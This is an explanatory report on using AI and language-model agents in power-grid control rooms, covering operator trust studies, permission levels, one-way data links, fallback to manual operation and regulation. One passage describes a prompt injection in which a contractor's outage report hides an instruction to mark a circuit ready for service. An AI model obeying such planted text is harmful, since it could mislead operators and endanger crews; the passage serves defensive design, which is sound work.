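Two studies took place in grid control rooms, though neither used a language model. *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations* (Wenskovitch, Jefferson and colleagues, 2022) tested a neural network that recommends fixes for problems found by contingency analysis. One experienced participant worked through seven scenarios on a 118-bus network in a replica control room, with and without the tool.

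He was slower with the tool in four of the seven scenarios, and said that interpreting its advice took longer than solving the problem without it. The tool identified equipment by bus number, but operators know substations by name. It also recommended disconnecting customers too often, and he solved every scenario without disconnecting any.

In one scenario, his solution with the tool disturbed the grid about half as much, on the study's scale, as his first solution without it. But he checked the advice so thoroughly that he took 918 seconds instead of 468. The simulated operating manual allowed 900 seconds for the most serious voltage violations. Too little trust can therefore also delay a solution beyond the time allowed.

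In another scenario he found a complete solution in the study program, then applied a shorter version to the simulated grid, confident that it would be enough. The shorter version left violations, and the figure on the study screen didn't apply to it because the software had checked only the complete solution. The study had only one participant, so it can show what to look for but not how common any of this is.

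Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues (2025), in *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool*, studied a tool in use at TenneT, a transmission operator based in the Netherlands. The tool suggests ways to relieve overloaded lines over the next 24 hours. All eight operators who use it took part and completed the test tasks with little help. Their trust in the tool was moderate, at 69 out of 100.

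The researchers recorded three operators at work. The operators first looked at what would happen without any action, then at which hours and lines were overloaded, and only then compared the tool's suggestions. They saw several options with the consequences of each, which gives an operator more to judge than a single recommendation to accept or refuse. But the test included no poor advice, so it can't show whether they would have noticed it.

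Yamani, Jackson and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthiness and Trust*, reviewed 41 papers for the nuclear industry and found that nobody had yet studied trust in language models under the particular risks of a nuclear plant. In other settings, higher risk sometimes made people rely on automation more and sometimes less, so a utility can't assume that high stakes will make its operators more careful.

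### Confident and hedged wording

Park and colleagues also varied the tone of their explanations. Participants reported an error in 50.4% of cases with hedged wording ("might", "seems"), 47.0% with neutral wording and 40.5% with confident wording ("clearly", "without doubt"). Their agreement with the model and their trust in it hardly changed. The difference between hedged and neutral wording is small enough to be chance, so the evidence for avoiding confident wording is stronger than the evidence for choosing hedged over neutral wording. The percentages also appear to include cases where the explanation was sound, so a confident tone may discourage mistaken objections as well as correct ones.

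A model's confident wording does not show that its figure is correct. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) asked three models from 2024 to answer multiple-choice questions and include a phrase expressing certainty. Across five languages, 15% of GPT-4o's strongly worded answers were wrong, compared with 39% and 49% for two Llama models. The Llama models were about equally accurate whatever certainty they expressed. Newer models may do better, but an operator cannot tell from an answer's tone whether they do.

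Rathi and colleagues cite experiments in which people relied on plain answers even more than on emphatic ones. Most figures in a control room are plain. "Circuit 2: 112%" contains no word such as "might" or "definitely", so removing emphatic language won't be enough to make people check it.

Hedging can help if it separates right answers from wrong ones. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), 210 people judged whether a partner in a puzzle game had placed the correct piece. Hedged messages lowered the partner's apparent confidence from 86 to 59 out of 100. People became better at telling correct moves from wrong ones, though they accepted slightly fewer correct moves (74% instead of 79%). In an exploratory version, where a threshold on the model's own uncertainty controlled the hedging, people accepted only 60% of correct moves, without a similar improvement in judgement.

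The players in that game were wrong about most pieces, so general suspicion was reasonable. In a control room, most figures should be right, and operators would soon stop noticing a "may" on every line. They can act on a specific statement, such as "based on a reading from 13:50" or "this has not been tested for stability".

### How much checking is worth the time

There is an obvious objection to all this. If operators have to verify everything an assistant tells them, they might as well do the work themselves, as the participant in the replica control room nearly concluded. But the five questions don't all have to be answered every time. A check is worth making if

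$$p \times d \times L > c$$

where $p$ is the chance that the figure is wrong, $d$ is the chance that the check would find the error, $L$ is the loss from acting on it and $c$ is the cost of the check. To take invented numbers, suppose that 1% of figures are wrong and a ten-minute check finds 80% of the errors. For a switching decision where a mistake would cost $200,000, the check is worth $1,600. If the mistake would cost $500, it is worth $4, and the engineer's time costs more than that.

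Nobody will work this out during an emergency. A company can do so in advance and turn the result into a short table:

| If the figure turns out wrong | Minutes available | Hours available |
|---|---|---|
| Little harm | Check its kind and age | Same, with occasional spot checks |
| Costly, but easy to reverse | Compare with displays and arithmetic, and finish confirming while acting | Rerun the study with a second tool |
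| Serious and hard to reverse | Get one independent measurement and follow the written procedure | Second tool, and review by another engineer |

$c$ includes the time a check takes, because waiting can itself do harm. A ten-minute study of circuit 2 would use up most of the time allowed by its 15-minute emergency rating. Written procedures already reflect this trade-off. Under the simulated manual in Wenskovitch and colleagues' study, operators could disconnect customers for a voltage violation only if the voltage would fall below 0.90 p.u. and might collapse.

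Software should make the quick checks easier. It can show the measured current next to the computed one, display the data's timestamp and let the operator open the source with one click. The operator can then concentrate on questions that software handles badly, such as whether the study matches the job the crew is about to do.

Spot checks give an estimate of $p$. If an engineer thoroughly checks 60 randomly chosen figures and finds no errors, the error rate for that kind of figure is probably below 5%. That may be good enough for internal reports but not for switching. The estimate no longer applies when the company changes the model, the tools or the kind of request.

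### Keeping the ability to check

The notepad estimate works only for an operator who has a feel for the network and knows roughly what a normal flow looks like. Operators develop this feel by solving problems, and an assistant that solves most of them leaves them little practice. *Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar difficulty in chemical plants, where operators watch automation for long periods and then suddenly have to take over when it fails.

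*The impact of the growing use of machine learning/Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of work by CIGRE, an international association of power engineers, warns that less human oversight can weaken people's understanding of how AI-driven decisions affect the grid. The warning draws on experience in financial markets. Direct measurements of skill loss among grid operators who use AI would be more convincing, but they don't seem to exist yet.

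In the replica control room, the participant took 150 to 194 seconds when he repeated three scenarios without the tool, compared with 462 to 591 the first time. This gives some indication of how much practice matters, but part of the gain came from remembering the particular answers, so the times are weak evidence of how quickly general skill fades.

Companies could regularly schedule shifts or simulator sessions with the assistant switched off, much as operators already train for failures of other tools. They could also plant wrong figures in training exercises, such as a loading for the wrong circuit or a voltage from yesterday's data, and record how many the operators find. The Ohio State researchers recommend testing people and AI together with good, mediocre and poor AI performance, because a trial with only good advice can't show how a team handles bad advice.

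## What a model may read, recommend and control

An operator who doubts an AI system's figure can call the substation to check it, but the call comes too late if the software has already sent an instruction based on that figure. A company therefore has to decide in advance what the language model may do on its own.

### Read tools and write tools

Rojas and colleagues divide an agent's tools into read tools and write tools. A read tool retrieves or computes information, such as a weather forecast, a market price or an event log. A write tool changes something, for instance by sending a control command, updating a schedule or submitting a market bid. They want every write tool behind a safeguard, such as a simulation, a rule check, an approval procedure or a person's confirmation.

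The boundary is less obvious for tools that change a simulation. PFAgent can disconnect a line in its copy of the network without affecting the grid. But if the control room shares that copy, the line will also be missing from the next engineer's study. A company should count a tool as a write tool if it changes anything other people rely on, including the shared network model, the shift log and the repair calendar.

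Giving a model both read and write access is riskier than giving it either alone. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in text that the model will read. A contractor's outage report might contain a hidden instruction to mark a circuit as ready for service. A model with only read access could wrongly tell an operator that the circuit is ready, but the operator might still check. A model that can also edit the outage schedule could change it before anyone looked.

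The most reliable way to keep an agent from using a write tool is to deny its account permission. An instruction in the prompt, such as "never change the schedule", leaves the agent able to change it. In guidance from December 2025, CISA and ASD's ACSC, the American and Australian government cybersecurity agencies, also advise companies to log an AI system's decisions under a separate identity. Investigators can then tell whether the assistant or the shift engineer changed a schedule.

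### Six levels of permission

A utility can extend permission in steps and ask for evidence before each one. The table shows one way to divide them.

| The model may | Main safeguard | Evidence needed to move up |
|---|---|---|
| Search documents | A link to the passage, with its edition and date | On a sample of real questions, it finds the right passage and admits when there is none |
| Read exported data | One-way transfer, with timestamps and quality flags | Its answers match the control room displays, including during data faults |
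| Run studies | A verification gate and a separate copy of the network | Engineers repeat a sample of studies and measure how often the set-up was wrong |
| Recommend | The operator decides, after seeing alternatives and their consequences | A log of good and bad advice that includes stressed days |
| Prepare an action for approval | A person approves the exact action, and separate software checks it against the rules | A long run of prepared actions that needed no correction, and successful fallback drills |
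| Act | Fixed limits that the model can't change, and an automatic stop | No higher level exists, but the company must keep checking that the results stay good |

A model can run a study to answer a specific question without weighing one aim against another. To recommend an action, it has to weigh aims such as avoiding the cost of running a more expensive generator and avoiding the harm of disconnecting a town. The company has to supply those priorities, because a power flow doesn't contain them.

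The next step is to let the assistant prepare a switching order for the operator to approve. The operator still decides, but can approve a finished five-step order with one click, whereas entering it by hand requires thinking about each step. The approval must therefore cover one exact action and expire when the grid changes. If the assistant prepares an order at 14:30, a line trips at 14:40 and the operator approves the order at 14:50, the software should block it and run the study again.

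Letting a model act without approval requires far more evidence than the other levels do. A company might accept at most one harmful action in 10,000. To show this at 95% confidence, it would need about 30,000 prepared actions, none of them harmful, by the formula for runs without a failure. At 20 actions a day, that would take about four years. If the supplier replaces the model during that time, the count starts again.

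### Where utilities have started

Pacific Gas and Electric announced in November 2024 that its Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California would use a generative AI product from the start-up Atomic Canyon, running on computers at the site. The product retrieves technical documents, which puts it on the lowest level. A wrong answer can mislead a technician, but the technician can check it against the document.

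The tool that Viebahn and colleagues studied at TenneT is allowed to do more, including recommending remedies for overloaded lines. It shows how a control room can organise AI advice, but because it isn't a language model, it doesn't show how reliable a language model's advice would be.

These two cases fit the general pattern that CISA and ASD's ACSC describe using the Purdue Model, which sorts industrial computers into levels. Sensors and actuators are at level 0, local controllers at level 1, and SCADA systems and operators' displays at level 2. Level 3 covers site-wide supervision, including databases of past measurements, and levels 4 and 5 are the business networks. The agencies say companies typically use predictive machine learning at levels 0 to 3 and language models at levels 4 and 5, where the language models may work on data exported from the lower levels.

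### Sending data out without letting commands in

Operational technology (OT) means the computers and devices that monitor and control physical equipment, as distinct from office IT. An assistant on the business network needs data from the OT network, and the connection that supplies the data could also let an attacker into that network.

CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend a push-based design to avoid this. A program on the OT side picks the values the assistant needs and sends them out, perhaps once a minute. The assistant has no login to the OT network and can't request anything from it. The agencies also recommend one-way transfer and an audited staging buffer. The buffer is a store between the two networks where the company can check what is leaving. The strictest version uses a data diode, a link with a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other, so no command can travel back.

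With one-way transfer, the assistant works from a copy of the grid data that is always slightly old, and it can't request a reading again if it didn't arrive. If the transfer stops at 15:05, the assistant may keep describing the grid as it was at 15:05 until somebody notices. The software should therefore stop answering questions about the present once the copy is too old.

The design protects the controls but not the exported data. The agencies warn that network diagrams, asset inventories and safety-related documents have lasting value to attackers, and that collecting operational data in one place makes it a better target. If a supplier trains a model on measurements, they can also stay in the model long after they would otherwise have lost their value. A company that sends data to an outside model should send only the fields required for the task, and its contract should state whether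 the supplier may train on them.

A one-way link also cannot stop bad advice, because a person can read a wrong setting on one screen and type it into another. The link does limit how far up the table a company can go. Searching, reading, running studies and recommending need only outbound data. To send a prepared switching order back, the company has to open a new path into the OT network or have an operator re-enter the order by hand, which is slower but makes the operator read each step.

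### Going back to manual operation

The agencies want every process that uses AI to have a way back to conventional automation or manual operation. They also advise companies to set thresholds for switching back and to write into their procedures how staff can bypass or replace the AI system.

Operators can go back to working without an assistant that runs studies fairly easily. The company might switch it off when its data are more than two minutes old, when three answers in a row fail verification, or when a reply takes longer than a minute. The operators can then use the solver and the displays directly, provided they still know how and the company has kept the licences and the old screens. The agencies list the loss of manual skills among the risks, so a company should have the operators on shift practise working without the assistant.

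An assistant that can act is harder to replace quickly than one that can only read or recommend. If it fails after the third step of a five-step switching order, the operator takes over a grid in a state that earlier studies may not have covered. The log has to show which steps the equipment completed, since these can differ from what the assistant requested. It also helps to write switching orders so that the grid is within limits after every step, not only the last.

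### How the contingency-repair agent performed

Rojas and colleagues' contingency-repair agent, GridDebugAgent, gives some evidence on the higher levels. Conventional software first collects the voltages and line loadings and classifies the failure. GPT-4o then tries repairs on the simulated network, such as changing a generator's output, switching a line or reducing demand.

Each of the three networks had 13 scenarios. The power flow didn't converge in four of them, three had voltage problems, three had overloaded lines, and two were contingencies. The last was the unmodified network, which can itself break strict limits. The paper's abstract loosely describes the whole set as "contingency cases".

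| Network | Fully repaired by the agent | Converged at the end | Violations before → after | After a single unsimulated repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 buses | 8 of 13 (61.5%) | 13 | 48 → 8 | 36 |
| 30 buses | 6 of 13 (46.2%) | 13 | 128 → 67 | 122 |
| 57 buses | 3 of 13 (23.1%) | 9 | 321 → 162 | 317 |
| All | 17 of 39 (43.6%) | 35 | 497 → 237 | 475 |

The agent removed 260 of the 497 violations, and the single repairs removed 22. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from trying an action, seeing the solver's result and trying again. Rojas and colleagues counted violations by running pandapower on the network the agent left behind, so the agent's own claims of success did not affect its score.

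The repair rate fell as the networks grew, from eight of 13 scenarios to three of 13. If the true rates were equal, a gap at least that large would still appear by chance about one time in nine. But Rojas and colleagues attribute the decline to runs on larger networks using up the iteration budget, which is plausible because the average number of tool calls more than tripled. A real transmission grid can have thousands of buses, so the 57-bus result is the most relevant of the three and probably still too favourable.

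The violation totals are harder to interpret than the repair rates, because a network without a converged solution has no valid voltages or flows to compare with the limits. Four of the 57-bus cases ended without one.

When they built the agent, Rojas and colleagues chose GPT-4o because it was good at calling tools, and they expect the design to work with other models. A newer model might repair many more cases, but they haven't tested one on this task.

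### Good enough to advise, not to act

These results support letting such an agent suggest repairs, since it left fewer violations than it found in 27 of the 39 cases. An engineer can start from a partial repair and the solver's list of remaining problems, and loses little by rejecting the repair. The display would need to show how much demand the repair disconnects, because the test counted a repair that cut off customers as a full success.

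These results don't support unsupervised action. The agent left 22 of 39 cases unrepaired, and its method depends on being able to undo mistakes. In a simulation, it can open a line, find that another line overloads, and restore a saved snapshot. On a live grid, restoring a snapshot wouldn't undo the effects of the overload.

It would be much safer for the agent to search in the simulator and apply only the repair that works, but the steps within that repair matter too. In the published example, the agent lowers the voltage settings of two generators before it runs the power flow again, so it never checks the state after only one has been lowered. The simulated network also has to match the real one when the repair is applied, and a power flow can't show whether the grid would stay stable during the change. Rojas and colleagues list real-time control and the coordination of protection equipment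 as open problems.

### What the agencies mean by a safety decision

Nine agencies from seven countries wrote the December 2025 guidance. Besides CISA and ASD's ACSC, they are the US National Security Agency, the FBI, and the national cybersecurity bodies of Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. Its clearest statement on language models is that they "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT environments, because AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions independently and can give the people who do make them plausible but false information.

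CISA and ASD's ACSC use "safety" only to mean functional safety, which depends on systems working correctly to prevent physical harm to people and property. Deciding whether a line is dead before a crew touches it is clearly a safety decision, and so is setting a relay that disconnects a damaged transformer. Choosing the cheaper of two generators is not a safety decision if either would keep the grid within limits. Relieving an overloaded line is a less clear case, but a cautious company would treat it as a safety decision because a hot conductor can sag into a tree.

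The statement concerns only making decisions, so it leaves room for an assistant that recommends, as long as the operator really decides. If operators approve 500 recommendations in a row, the company can't tell from the approvals whether they examined any of them, and because of automation bias they probably examined fewer as time went on. The company would get better evidence by occasionally planting a bad recommendation to see whether operators catch it.

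For systems that only advise, the agencies suggest feeding the recommendations into the company's existing procedure for approving changes. They are more cautious about AI that controls equipment directly, because a problem can escalate before operators notice it. They advise companies to limit active control without a human in the loop. Where AI does change control logic, they suggest using safety thresholds or readings from other sensors to signal when a person should step in.

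They also advise a company introducing a system to ask first whether an established tool would do the job. The company should then test the AI on equipment built for testing, and later on realistic systems that include actual hardware but don't control anything in service. It should move the AI to production only after those tests, and then for further testing. Companies should ask suppliers for the ability to turn AI features off and to run without a constant connection to the supplier's cloud. They should also ask to be told promptly if the supplier finds that its product can give improper advice.

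The guidance covers dams, water treatment and traffic control as well as electricity, so it contains no figures for a grid. It recommends "sufficient" testing outside production but doesn't specify an acceptable error rate, so a utility has to set its own thresholds. The agencies acknowledge that current AI standards mostly suit office IT, and that nobody knows whether tools for explaining a model's decisions are good enough for operational technology.

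### Binding rules, contracts and advice

The guidance has no legal force, and the agencies state that following it is voluntary. NERC's November 2024 white paper on AI and machine learning in real-time operations is also advisory. It focuses on control rooms and treats AI as support for operators, who remain responsible for decisions. Regulators can't fine a company for ignoring a white paper, but the company might have to explain its choice after an accident.

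| Document | Force in October 2026 | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| NERC's security standards | Binding on the US companies they cover | Computer systems that can affect the grid, with or without AI |
| EU AI Act | Law, with the duties for high-risk systems due in December 2027 | AI used as a safety component in electricity supply |
| Model makers' usage policies | Binding by contract | What customers may do with a model |
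| CISA and ASD's ACSC's guidance | Voluntary | AI in OT across critical infrastructure |
| NERC's white paper | Voluntary | AI in real-time grid operations |

NERC's Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards classify computer systems as having a high, medium or low impact on the grid. The basic test is whether the failure or misuse of a device would harm reliable operation within 15 minutes. An agent that could open circuit breakers would clearly meet this test, while a tool that drafts letters would not. An assistant that recommends actions is harder to classify. The company could argue that an operator decides whether to act on the recommendations, but this argument is weaker if operators depend on the assistant during emergencies.

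These standards change often. CIP-003-9, on security management, took effect on 1 April 2026, according to the *CMEP Monthly Update Letter March 2026* (2026) from ReliabilityFirst, a regional body that oversees compliance. FERC has also approved a later version, CIP-003-11, which requires password protections for remote users and intrusion detection on low-impact systems, according to T&D World's *FERC Approves Rules to Strengthen Reliability of American Power Grid*. The same decisions updated 11 standards to allow the secure use of virtualization, which lets one physical machine run several virtual computers. That could matter to a utility that wants to host a language model on shared servers inside its own network.

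The standards may still miss changes that matter for AI. CIP-010 requires companies to control configuration changes to their systems against a recorded baseline. Ampyx Cyber's *AI Change Management for Utilities*, a consultancy's post from September 2026, points out that a supplier can update a model and alter how a tool behaves without changing that baseline, so the utility's change process may miss it. The installed program can stay the same while the model it calls changes. This gap is easy to understand, though consultancies have an interest in finding such gaps. A utility can reduce the problem by paying for a fixed model version and repeating its own tests before it accepts a new one.

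NERC has drawn up a CIP Roadmap to assess the existing standards, evaluate emerging risks and identify missing protections, according to ReliabilityFirst's *CMEP Monthly Update Letter February 2026* (2026). The roadmap creates no duties until NERC turns it into standards and FERC approves them.

Recent headlines about reliability standards "for AI" are mostly about AI as a customer that uses electricity. On 16 July 2026 FERC ordered NERC to file mandatory standards for computational loads, including AI data centres, by 31 December 2026, and a work plan for further standards by 1 March 2027 (POWER, *FERC Orders Mandatory NERC Reliability Standards*). FERC is concerned that such sites can change their demand almost instantly and upset the voltage. In mid-October, Walton (2026) reported in *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption* that the proposed rules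 still needed approval from NERC's board and federal regulators. As drafted, the rules apply to loads of 50 MW or more connected at 100 kV or above, and they don't govern what a control room may let a language model do.

### The EU AI Act and the model makers' terms

Under the EU AI Act, an AI system is generally high-risk if it is intended as a safety component in the management and operation of electricity supply. The Act's introductory text describes such components as systems that directly protect the physical integrity of the infrastructure, or people's health and safety, but are not necessary for the infrastructure to function. A system that detects a dangerous overload and disconnects the line would probably qualify, while a document-search tool probably would not. The Act also exempts some systems that do only narrow or preparatory tasks. Whether an assistant that recommends how to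 relieve an overload is high-risk depends largely on what its supplier intends it for and how much it influences the decision.

Under the EU AI Act, suppliers of high-risk systems have to manage risks, build in automatic logging and design the systems so that people can oversee them, ignore their output or stop them. The Act specifically mentions automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. Companies that use such a system have to monitor it, keep its logs and assign competent staff to oversee it. The EU has postponed these duties from August 2026 to December 2027.

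The Act would let a company use a language model as a safety component if the system met the requirements, whereas the voluntary guidance from CISA and ASD's ACSC advises against letting one make safety decisions at all. A European utility that followed only the Act would still have to show that the model was accurate and robust enough for the purpose, which would be difficult on present evidence.

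Model makers also set conditions. The usage policies that OpenAI published in October 2025 don't allow customers to automate high-stakes decisions in critical infrastructure without human review. Meta's broader policy for Llama 3.1 bans uses that risk death or injury, and lists operating critical infrastructure as an example. The policy applies even if a utility runs the model on its own computers. Using Llama 3.1 to write a planning study is hard to describe as operating the grid, but letting it control equipment would probably break the terms.

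Such terms bind a customer by contract, and the supplier's usual remedy for a breach is to withdraw access. If that happened during a storm, the control room would need its fallback at the worst time. Suppliers can also change their terms at short notice, so a company should check the current version whenever it grants an assistant more permissions.

### The case for letting the model act

The main arguments for more autonomy are speed and workload. ERCOT writes that operators must respond quickly to changes in demand and generation, and that machine learning could help them make faster and better-informed decisions at critical moments. CIGRE cites data overload, unfamiliar operating conditions and a growing mental load on operators. If software has already identified the right action, waiting for a busy operator can do harm.

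Some grid failures are too fast for a language model as well as for an operator, which weakens the case for using models for their speed. The final stage of the Iberian blackout took 24 seconds. An operator could not approve anything in that time, and a language model would be too slow if it needed about ten seconds for each round of work, as the charging agent did, and perhaps dozens of tool calls to find a repair. Relays and other automatic schemes already act in a fraction of a second, and engineers can test their fixed rules in advance. Where those schemes fall short, a better relay setting or a faster automatic controller would help more than a language model.

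A language model could make a difference when there are several minutes to act, and most of that time goes into working out what to do. If an engineer needs ten minutes to study an overload and one minute to approve a remedy, an agent that does the study in two minutes cuts the total from eleven minutes to three. Removing the approval would save only one more minute and eliminate the last chance to notice if the agent had studied the wrong line.

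The workload argument is stronger, because approving requests also takes work. An operator who receives 200 requests a day must handle one about every seven minutes, day and night, and will probably stop reading them carefully. Approval without careful reading may be worse than no human check, because everyone else assumes that someone is reviewing the requests.

Software can handle routine cases without asking for approval, which leaves operators with fewer approvals to give and more time for each. For example, an automatic controller might adjust a transformer's tap by one step whenever a voltage drifts, within limits that an engineer has set. Grid companies have long used such controllers, and CISA and ASD's ACSC note that some modern local controllers also run small predictive models for tasks such as balancing load. These controllers don't need a language model because there is no request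 to interpret.

A language model's flexibility would be most valuable in unusual events for which nobody has written a rule, since it can combine an odd alarm, a maintenance note and a new study in a way that a fixed controller can't. But these are also the events for which a company has the fewest past cases to test it on. Simulated emergencies can partly make up for this if people other than the agent's developers choose them and the simulated networks are as large as the real one. Until an agent does well on such tests, a company can use it to find and compare remedies while an operator decides which one to carry out.
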